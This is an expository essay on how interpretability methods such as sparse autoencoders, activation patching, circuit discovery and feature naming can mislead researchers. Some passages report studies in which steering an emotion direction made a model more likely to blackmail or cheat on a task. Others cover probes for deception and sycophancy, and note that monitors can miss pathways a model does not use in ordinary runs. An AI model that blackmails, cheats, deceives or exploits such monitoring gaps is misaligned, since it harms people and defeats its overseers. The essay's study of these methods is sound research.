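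Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" and a second invented word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once trees and sidewalks also appear on their own.

Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list will tend to recover the most common directions first, if it allows the right number of active features. This fits the synthetic results, in which autoencoders found the common directions and missed the rare ones. It also leads to predictions that could have turned out false:

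- Features in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
- A broad feature, such as one for animals, may split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, but should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both.

The tests used two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. Between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the match rate was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. On hierarchies of places, species and word beginnings, the two largest dictionary sizes recovered every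 level best, and some broad features disappeared and then returned.

These results are hard to explain if features are only artefacts of the seed or of one collection of texts. They don't contradict Paulo and Belrose, since a core of common features could be stable while many rarer ones change from run to run. But the texts also share a lot, including most of their vocabulary, and a randomised network would preserve much of that similarity. Repeating the tests on randomised embedding models would show how many of the shared features come from training. The results also may not carry over to the intermediate layers of models that generate text.

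### Tasks with independent answers

A more direct test of a dictionary is to use it on a problem whose answer is known independently. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses learned features to match items in formal mathematics, computer code and biomedical vocabularies. The correct matches don't depend on the autoencoder or on anyone's description of its features. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so it is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

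The paper tested whether the learned features were responsible by replacing the encoder with a random one that had the same 131,072 features and the same sparsity. The criterion, set beforehand, was that the learned features had to clearly outperform the random ones on at least 12 of 16 tests. They outperformed them on 16 of 17 comparisons and tied on the other, which involved the programming language C#. The gap was between 0.10 and 0.55 in formal mathematics and between 0.10 and 0.13 on the biomedical tasks. A frozen encoder did quite well on Korznikov and colleagues' sparse probing test, but that test needs only one feature that happens to fit. Matching seems to need many good features at once, which are less likely to occur by chance.

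Features learned from board games can also be checked independently, because anyone can see whether a knight is on a given square. Heap and colleagues cite work by Adam Karvonen and others in which autoencoders extracted much more of the structure of chess games from trained transformers than from random ones. In chess, then, the features reflect what training added to the network. Heap and colleagues caution that language may differ because its concepts are often tied to rare words, which even a random network can separate, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

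## Interventions and circuits

Probes and sparse autoencoders only read a network's activations. To find out whether the network uses what they detect, researchers change an internal value and measure how the output changes, as in the experiments that deleted grammatical information from BERT. This is called an intervention, and the change in output is another statistic of the network. Researchers combine many of these measurements to identify a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections thought to carry out a task.

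### Three kinds of intervention

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The experimenter runs the network on an input, runs it again with the component's activation set to 0 or to its average, and subtracts the first output from the second. In the toy network f = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), the internal unit h is 3 at the input (2, 1), so the output is 9. Setting h to 0 lowers the output by 9. Setting it to 1, its average over the four possible inputs, lowers the output by 6. Both numbers are correct, so a report of an ablation has to state the replacement value.

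Activation patching takes the replacement from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter stores one component's activation from this run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the usual one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the effect of a component e as the patched output minus the normal one:

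S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here x is the input, x′ is the input that supplies the replacement, Mₑ is the component's activation, and Y is whatever output the experimenter measures, such as the score for "Paris".

An interchange intervention tests a whole proposed algorithm. One task in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) has four items, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the two results. For the items (a, a, b, b), both pairs match and the answer is "yes". The experimenter then replaces the left pair's result with the one from (a, b, c, c), where the left pair doesn't match, and the algorithm answers "no".

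The experimenter makes the same swap in the network, using the activations that supposedly hold the result for the left pair. If the network also answers "no", the intervention has succeeded. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

### From an effect to a location

Once someone has specified the network, the inputs and the replacement, the effect of an intervention has exactly one value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this but points out that the value doesn't determine where a mechanism is. For example, cutting a telephone cable ends a call, though the cable didn't produce the conversation. An important component can also seem unimportant, because other components sometimes take over when an experimenter ablates it, and the output then hardly changes.

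*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Its example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations shows an association. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows the effect of an intervention on the tested prompts. It doesn't establish that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same edit would work against new ways of tricking the model. The paper also places circuit discovery on the intervention rung, because ablating a circuit shows that it affects the model's behaviour but not that the behaviour is located only there.

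A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it. Joshi and colleagues think most counterfactual claims can't be verified without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for a fully specified edit, because anyone with the weights can make the edit and rerun the prompt. Their view is right for questions such as "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?", because nobody knows which edit would count as recognising it.

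### Queries, allowed explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that has to answer questions about the network. A researcher chooses three things:

- a distribution of queries, μ, where a query is any well-defined question, such as "What does the network output if this activation is 0?";
- a class of allowed explanations, ℰ, such as all the circuits in the network;
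- an error measure, D, which compares an explanation's answer with the network's.

The average error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[ D(q(network), Sₑ(q)) ], with q drawn from μ

where q(network) is the true answer to the query and Sₑ(q) is the answer that e gives. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest average error, apart from differences that the researcher has declared irrelevant beforehand.

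Familiar measures fit this scheme. For interchange intervention accuracy, the queries are equally likely swaps, and D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the accuracy is 1 − L. Identifiability depends on the queries and the allowed explanations as well as on the network. For example, a researcher who allows only one explanation always gets a unique answer. The paper asks researchers to disclose such choices so that readers can treat them as assumptions.

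The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the data sample, the seed or the settings, or comes from many tests without a correction.
- Poor fit: even the best allowed explanation answers the queries badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the quantity measured isn't the one in the claim, as when someone reports that a network computes a concept because a probe can decode it.

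More data reduces estimation error but can't cure the other three.

### Two pathways that do the same job

The paper's smallest example of non-identifiability has an input X that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network copies X into two internal units and combines them:

A = X

B = X

Y = A or B

The output Y therefore always equals X. The allowed explanations are the circuits ∅ (no units), {A}, {B} and {A, B}. We run a circuit by setting every unit outside it to 0.

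The usual faithfulness test checks whether a circuit reproduces the network's normal output. Running {A} sets B to 0, so Y = A or 0, which equals X. Running {B} also gives X, and {A, B} is the full network. Only ∅ fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1. The other three circuits all have an error of exactly 0, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish them.

A preference for small circuits leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats them alike must rank the two circuits equally. Worse, the preference rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that contains every unit that can produce the output. Suppose Y = 1 means that a model complies with a dangerous request. If an engineer trusts the circuit {A} and disables A, the model will still comply, because B also produces Y = 1.

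Interventions on single units distinguish the tied circuits. Setting A to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever X is. The circuit {B} doesn't contain A, so it still predicts Y = X and is wrong when X is 0. The table gives the error of each circuit for five queries, with p = ½.

| Circuit | Normal run | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
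| {A} | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| {B} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These queries make the task identifiable, and {A, B} is the answer. When at least one explanation is perfect, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. In a large network, it is hard to know which queries to add, because a backup pathway may be active on only some inputs.

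A single measurement can mislead even in this tiny network. Ablating A never changes Y, because B keeps Y at 1 when X is 1, and A is already 0 when X is 0. But patching A from a run with X = 1 into a run with X = 0 changes Y from 0 to 1. Someone who ran only one of these experiments would call A either irrelevant or decisive, depending on which one they ran.

### All the explanations of a small network

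Trained networks also have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own, kept those that always gave the right output, and looked for logic gates such as AND and OR that matched each unit's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, which had an average of 535.8 logic-gate interpretations each.

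They also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units where interchange interventions always succeeded. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, with a total of 159 possible placements.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, as one would expect if learning more gates leaves less spare capacity.

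The largest counts overstate the disagreement. The paper lists all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. One unit in it is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. The unit computes NOR ("neither input is 1") if we put the cut-off between the upper two levels, and NAND ("not both inputs are 1") if we put it between the lower two. These readings are compatible, because each describes part of the behavior of a unit that roughly counts how many inputs are 1. Other readings differ only on combinations of values that never occur.

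Some of the algorithms are also closer than they look. In the same network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR passed every interchange test. Two of the four are

not (x₁ and x₂), and (x₁ or x₂)

not ((x₁ and x₂) or not (x₁ or x₂))

The second formula is the first with the negations moved, and the search placed both on the same units. Even for the first formula, either of two units can stand for "x₁ or x₂", so reporting one of them as *the* place where the network computes it would be arbitrary.

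We can't tell from such small networks how common the problem is in language models. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to demonstrate that it does.

### How much a discovered circuit varies

Because nobody can list every circuit in a language model, researchers estimate the effect of each connection, average it over a set of prompts, and keep the strongest connections. Exact patching needs separate runs for every connection and prompt. A popular shortcut, edge attribution patching, instead estimates each effect by multiplying the change in activation by the slope of the output. This estimate can be far off when the output is curved or has a kink. For the output max(0, h − 2), changing h from 3 to 0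 lowers the output by 1, but the shortcut predicts a fall of 3 because the slope at h = 3 is 1.

In their 2025 variance study, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much the resulting circuits depend on these steps. They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks: completing a sentence with the right person's name, making a verb agree with its noun, and choosing a year later than a given one. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

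They then drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts, and searched for a circuit with each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 connections each means sharing about 72. The overlap was higher for freshly generated datasets (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799), although the last average leaves out the verb task, for which they wrote no paraphrases.

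Changing the search settings could change the circuit almost completely. For the year task in one Llama model, six of seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. Yet one of these six had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit. One would expect this if several different circuits explained the behaviour about equally well, though none perfectly.

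On the name task, the circuits again overlapped very little, but all seven disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because they all fit poorly, their differences don't show that several good explanations exist. The paper also warns that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because some of it may be noise that better estimates would remove.

The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This is a sensible minimum, but an incomplete circuit can pass. In the two-pathway network, for example, a search that always tries A first would return {A} every time, with a perfect index of 1.

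### Alignment maps that fit random networks

Interchange interventions are stricter than the usual faithfulness test, and they distinguish the circuits in the two-pathway example. But the experimenter must decide which activations hold each variable of the algorithm. Because a variable may be spread over many units, researchers usually train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates between two inputs and convert the result back into activations.

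Most studies only allow linear maps, which can rotate the coordinates but not bend them. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this limit, and under five assumptions, interchange interventions can align any algorithm with any network. The three main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, that some activations at each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network solves the task. The other two are that the set of possible inputs is countable and that there are enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

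The first two assumptions explain how the map, rather than the network, can compute the algorithm's variables. The activations determine exactly which input the network received, so a flexible map can calculate any variable of the algorithm from them. After the swap, it can produce activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. A powerful probe can similarly compute a label that the network never computed.

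Experiments confirmed that training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that chooses the right name to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". They applied it to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size tested. In the matching-pairs task, it exceeded 80% in a randomly initialised network.

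Linear maps gave more informative results. Accuracy with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance as the largest Pythia model trained, and came close to perfect only at the end. With the most flexible map, accuracy was near perfect from the start, long before the model could do the task. This favours linear maps for this task, but it doesn't prove that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Even the linear map sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy.

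Another test is whether the map still works on new material. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the training and test sentences contained different names, apparently because it had learned how to handle particular names. Holding out whole names is therefore a stricter check than holding out sentences, and researchers can use it even without a theory of how the network stores information.

### A misleading direction

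Even patching along one linear direction can mislead. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that simply returns its input x. It has three internal units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is 0 for every input, and the third determines the output. Suppose x is 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The activations for the two inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They differ by (2, 2, 0) along this direction, so the patched activations are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

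The network now behaves as if its input were 5, but we haven't changed the unit that carries the input. Patching the first unit alone has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on it. Patching the second alone has no effect either, because it is 0 for both inputs. But the first unit differs between the inputs, and the second can affect the output. Patching along the direction that combines them therefore activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

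Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. They took a layer that earlier work had found contributed little to this task, and trained a direction in it so that patching the direction would switch the model towards the wrong name. They measured success as the percentage by which the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, so 100% meant that the preference disappeared.

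| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The trained direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| A direction in the model's main stream of activations | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one direction within it weakened that answer a lot. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the rest of the model eliminated most of this weakening. In the same check on a direction in the residual stream, the effect of patching stayed almost unchanged, so patching a direction can also find something the model uses.

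The toy network is weaker evidence than this experiment. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that its labels are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

A reply by Zhengxuan Wu and others defended the training method behind these directions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* recounts one of their arguments, that the method's explanations still allow people to predict and manipulate the model. That is a good defence for an engineer who only wants to push the output towards one name and tests the edit on the relevant prompts. It doesn't help someone who wants to monitor the model, because the new pathway may be inactive during an ordinary run.

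### One true algorithm, or the simplest one

A realist can object that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not our tests can find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject this view, but argues that naming the algorithm still requires evidence that singles it out. The two-pathway network supports both sides, because there is a fact about how it works (either unit can produce the output) that the faithfulness test alone can't reveal.

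Realism is harder to apply to the unit that computes NOR at one cut-off and NAND at another. The weights determine exactly what the unit does, so the dispute is only about which short description to give it. If the allowed explanations contain only logic gates, perhaps none of them is the true algorithm, and a realist should allow richer ones. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Two explanations of a network that predict the same result for every possible intervention are equally useful for controlling it. If their predictions differ for some intervention, researchers can run it to find out which explanation is wrong.

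Others hope to choose among explanations by preferring simpler ones, as scientists often do. This clearly helps against very flexible alignment maps, which can fit a network that has learned nothing, but it helps less with circuits. In the exhaustive searches of small networks, sparsity did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra unit should disqualify an entirely different explanation. Training also does not strongly favor networks that are simple in this sense, since a second copy of X does not make the output less accurate.

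When several explanations fit the evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the two-pathway network, someone who has only run the faithfulness test should report that either A or B alone would be enough to produce the output. An engineer who reads that report will know to disable both.

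## How names and labels add meaning that was not measured

People usually name a learned feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and finding something they have in common, such as "references to coffee". They then assume that the model is processing something about coffee whenever the feature is active, and they expect the model to stop writing about coffee when they switch the feature off. Neither conclusion follows from the few texts they read. Those texts may not be typical of what activates the feature, they may have several things in common, and the name may be broader than any of them.

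### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in a single neuron in BERT's final layer. Among questions from Quora, the neuron was most active on those about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active on those that began with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, it was most active on those that described people taking a document, business card or walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron a name that didn't fit the other two.

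Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in BERT's activations, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

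Suppose BERT gave each sentence only two activations, and the neuron produced the first. The Quora sentences that activate it most might all lie near (5, 9), and the top Wikipedia sentences near (5, −9), so the neuron's value is about 5 for both groups. The Quora sentences resemble one another because they share the second number as well as the first, and BERT places similar sentences close together. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. The outermost sentences in almost any direction will then tend to be close together, and so have something in common.

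Some directions do keep a meaning across collections. Within one collection, about a quarter of the pairings of a neuron with a common word showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Chance would produce a trend in 1.7% of pairings within one collection. Only 1.9% of pairings showed a trend in all four collections, but chance would produce far fewer.

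The obvious remedy is to use varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes the top examples for the neurons it studies from at least two parts of The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. It also studies only neurons that predict one particular next word, which makes a stable meaning more likely. The paper notes that a neuron could still mislead if its highest activations all came from one kind of text, and it leaves lower activations to later work.

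### Can people recognise the names?

If people find patterns so easily, they may also accept any fluent name a language model suggests. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tested this while building Steerling-8B, a language model with over 33,000 named concepts built in. They had another language model tag 44 million pieces of text, grouped similar tags, and had the model name each group.

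They then represented each concept by the words most typical of its texts, using the ratio

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

where P(w | c) is how often word w occurs in texts with concept c, and P(w) is how often it occurs overall. If "goalkeeper" is one word in 1,000 in texts about football and one in 100,000 elsewhere and overall, its lift is about 100.

In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists for 100 concepts, invented a name for each list they were given, and rated how clearly the list formed a concept. They judged the list recognisable in 55% of ratings, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the machine's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from other, similar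 concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

This is good evidence that the machine's names describe the word lists at least as well as people's names do. Asking people to invent a name first is a stricter test than asking them to approve one, because they can report that they see no concept. But the test only compares names with words and doesn't examine what happens inside a network. "Coffee" is a good name for a list of "coffee", "espresso" and "barista", even if the feature that someone attaches to the list responds to a few letters.

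### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) named their study, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, after such a feature. They examined a public set of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers and the usual machine-written descriptions.

| Description | What activated the feature |
|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | Coffee words in English, German and Japanese |
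| "references to coffee" | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
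| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Nearly 97% of all tokens |

The "coff" feature behaves consistently, and only its name is wrong. When Ronge and colleagues strongly suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". An engineer who suppressed the feature to stop the model discussing coffee would also have changed how it writes about funerals.

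Features with the same name did not always behave the same way. Three features in different layers were all called "references to coffee", but they were active on different words and had different effects on the model's writing. Layer 18 had five features with coffee in their descriptions. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that fitted its description especially well. The intended feature responded more strongly than the other four in only two of the five cases.

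Names based on what activates a feature can also be poor guides to its effects. Strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only strengthening it further produced tennis. This example is less convincing than the coffin example because the experiment sampled text with one fixed seed, so a small change in probabilities could have changed the sampled word by chance.

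Ronge and colleagues looked for revealing examples and did not estimate how many names are wrong. They also found features whose abstract names were accurate, such as one for expressions of regret and sadness. They argue that when safety depends on the names, even a few failures this easy to find are a concern. That seems right for anyone who plans to rely on a particular feature, but it is no reason to think that most names are bad.

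Half a century earlier, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), calling them wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands, and so may readers of the program. McDermott suggested calling the routine something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements understanding. We can do the same with the "coff" feature by calling it "feature 30028 in layer 29". We then have only a list of words on which it was active and some changes in the model's output, and the list does not rule out coffins.

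### When the name comes first

Concept bottleneck models seem to avoid the problem, because their designers choose the names before training. One part of the network learns to score each named trait in an image, and another makes the final prediction from these scores. The standard test uses photographs of 200 bird species and 112 traits, such as beak shape or wing colour. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated what the scores respond to.

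The training labels sometimes differ from what the pictures show. Researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote, so a bird can have a label for its leg colour when a branch hides its legs. These species-wide labels agree with what an annotator saw in the individual photograph only about 82% of the time, yet standard models match the species-wide labels about 95% of the time. The models probably recognise the species and predict its typical traits, even when those traits are hidden.

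Saralajew and colleagues then trained a model that had to calculate each score from one small patch of the image, so they could see which patch it used. For traits of the head, the patch was near the head 80% of the time. For traits of the body, it was near the body only 18% of the time, because the model often used the head instead. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, and the species determined all the labels. Training on labels for individual photographs raised the figure for body traits to 46% but lowered it for head traits to 59%. Tail traits reached only 8%.

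They also blurred the part of the bird that a trait describes. In a popular type of model that stores extra information alongside its scores, this lowered the trait's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random part did. Blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, but someone reading the trait scores would hardly have noticed that the image had changed.

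A birdwatcher also infers the colour of hidden legs from the species, so such a score may be a sensible guess about the bird. It misleads people who treat it as a report of what is visible. The designers of these models want users to be able to correct a mistaken score and get a better prediction. But if the score for "curved beak" reflects the species, the rest of the network has learned to use it as a sign of the species, and a correction based on the beak will not have that meaning. Saralajew and colleagues did not test such corrections, so the size of this effect is unknown.

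### How experts read the tools

Professional training doesn't reliably prevent these misreadings. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools, including SHAP, and then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the tools' graphs showed, and many trusted the tools too readily. The tools were meant for data scientists, and the graphs had much plainer names than "deception" or "fear".

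The hotel-review experiments are another reason for caution, because random highlighting helped people nearly as much as LIME's heatmaps did. People also differ in how readily they see meaning. One of Bolukbasi and colleagues' six annotators recorded an average of 1.6 patterns per direction, while another recorded only 0.56. Showing people the same activations under different names, such as "feature 30028" and "references to coffee", would measure more directly how much the name adds.

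### Reverse inference

Some researchers start with a concept instead of a feature. They show a network examples of the concept, find activations that respond, and then treat those activations as a sign of the concept. Neuroscientists call this last step reverse inference. For example, they might find that pain activates a brain region, then conclude from activity in that region that someone is in pain.

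Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used Bayes' rule to work out how much such an inference is worth:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) · P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose a region is active in 90% of tasks that involve love and 30% of tasks that don't, and that 10% of all tasks involve love. Activity in the region then raises the probability that a task involves love from 10% to 25%. If only 1% of tasks involve love, activity raises it to about 3%. Activity in a region that responds to many things is therefore weak evidence for any one of them. Inferring love from activity without this calculation is much the same mistake as reading a p-value as the probability that a drug does nothing.

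In 2011, a column in *The New York Times* used brain scans to argue that people literally love their iPhones. The evidence included activity in the insula, a region deep within the brain. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied that the insula takes part in several psychological processes, and that studies of decision making link it more often with negative emotions than with positive ones. Someone could have used the same scans to argue that people dread their phones.

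Researchers can run a neural network on millions of ordinary texts and count how often a direction is active when the concept it is named after is absent. Because this count is relatively easy to get, they should report it along with how strongly the direction responds when the concept is present.

### Features named after mental states

Names from psychology need the most care, because readers know a lot about how desperate or deceitful people behave and may expect the same of the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied directions named after emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. The "desperate" direction is the average activations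 on the "desperate" stories minus the average over all the emotions. To reduce the influence of other properties of text, the researchers then removed from each direction any part that lay along the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues.

This recipe returns a direction for every word on the list, including "sleepy" and "worthless", so finding a "desperate" direction is no evidence that the model gets desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the same recipe could produce directions for hunger or physical soreness. They also found that the directions differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, as human ratings of emotions do. They don't find this surprising, because they would expect a simple analysis of the emotion words to give a similar result.

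The experiments on the model's behaviour are more informative. The model was shown pairs of activities from a set of 64 and chose one from each pair. The researchers turned these choices into chess-style ratings, from roughly 600 for defrauding elderly people to 2,500 for being trusted with something important. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" direction, the higher its rating tended to be, with a correlation of 0.71. Adding that direction to the model's activations while it read an activity raised the activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In other tests, strengthening "desperate" made the model more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a task, and strengthening "calm" made it less likely to do so.

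Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning that an internal representation of an emotion concept produces behaviour like that of a person with the emotion. They state repeatedly that this doesn't imply any feeling. They also report that, unlike a person's emotions, the directions are active for the emotions of the user and fictional characters as well as for the model's own role, and mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The "sad" direction may not stay active during a cheerful sentence, whereas a bereaved person remains sad while reading one.

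Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate probe to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state, even when the speaker was hiding it. The probe chose among 15 emotions and was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. When they ran it on ordinary documents, its top examples contained little emotion, so they did not call it a hidden-emotion detector. Many papers would have used that name based on the accuracy alone.

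The "desperate" direction most strongly promotes words including "urgent" and "bankrupt", so "urgency" might describe it about as well. When the model kept rechecking its answers, the directions for "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" were all active. A reader's picture of the model will depend on which of these words a report uses. "Repeated checking" would describe the same passages without suggesting a disorder.

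Later readers can easily add meaning that was not measured. A commentary by Luo Lab, *how emotions affect llms*, concludes that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring for extreme activations, which makes sense if those activations predict bad behaviour. This monitoring does not depend on the word "psychiatric", which implies a patient and a diagnosis that nobody has established.

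Researchers have used similar methods for character traits and deception. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared a model's activations under instructions that encouraged or discouraged traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Adding the resulting direction made the trait more visible in the model's answers, as judged by another language model. They measured the difference between two sets of instructions, and a model might cause harm in ways that resemble neither. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used linear probes to separate honest from deceptive answers. The probes were very accurate on their test sets, but the researchers judged them insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

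### The case for human words

McDermott's remedy has a drawback, because nobody can think about 30,000 features by number. A name also makes a finding testable. Ronge and colleagues could discover that the "coff" feature had the wrong name only because that name implied the feature would not respond to coffins. Similarly, a researcher studying a direction named "desperate" might test whether it makes blackmail more likely, but probably wouldn't think of that test if the direction were just called "direction 57".

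The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a more general defence in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). The best way to predict a chess program's next move is usually to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, since tracing its electronics would take far longer. On Dennett's view, describing a system as having beliefs and desires is justified if doing so reliably predicts its behaviour, and there is no need to find a separate inner object that is the desire. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly argue that whether the model's emotions are like ours may not matter for understanding what it does.

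This defence justifies a word only as far as the predictions people draw from it come true. Someone who reads the label "desperate" will correctly predict that the model cheats more when researchers strengthen the direction. But someone who expects the desperation to last, as it does in people, will often be wrong about this model. Dennett's argument is also about the behaviour of a whole system, so it gives less support to naming one direction inside it. It can make sense to say that a chess program wants to win even if no part of it could sensibly be called the wish to win.

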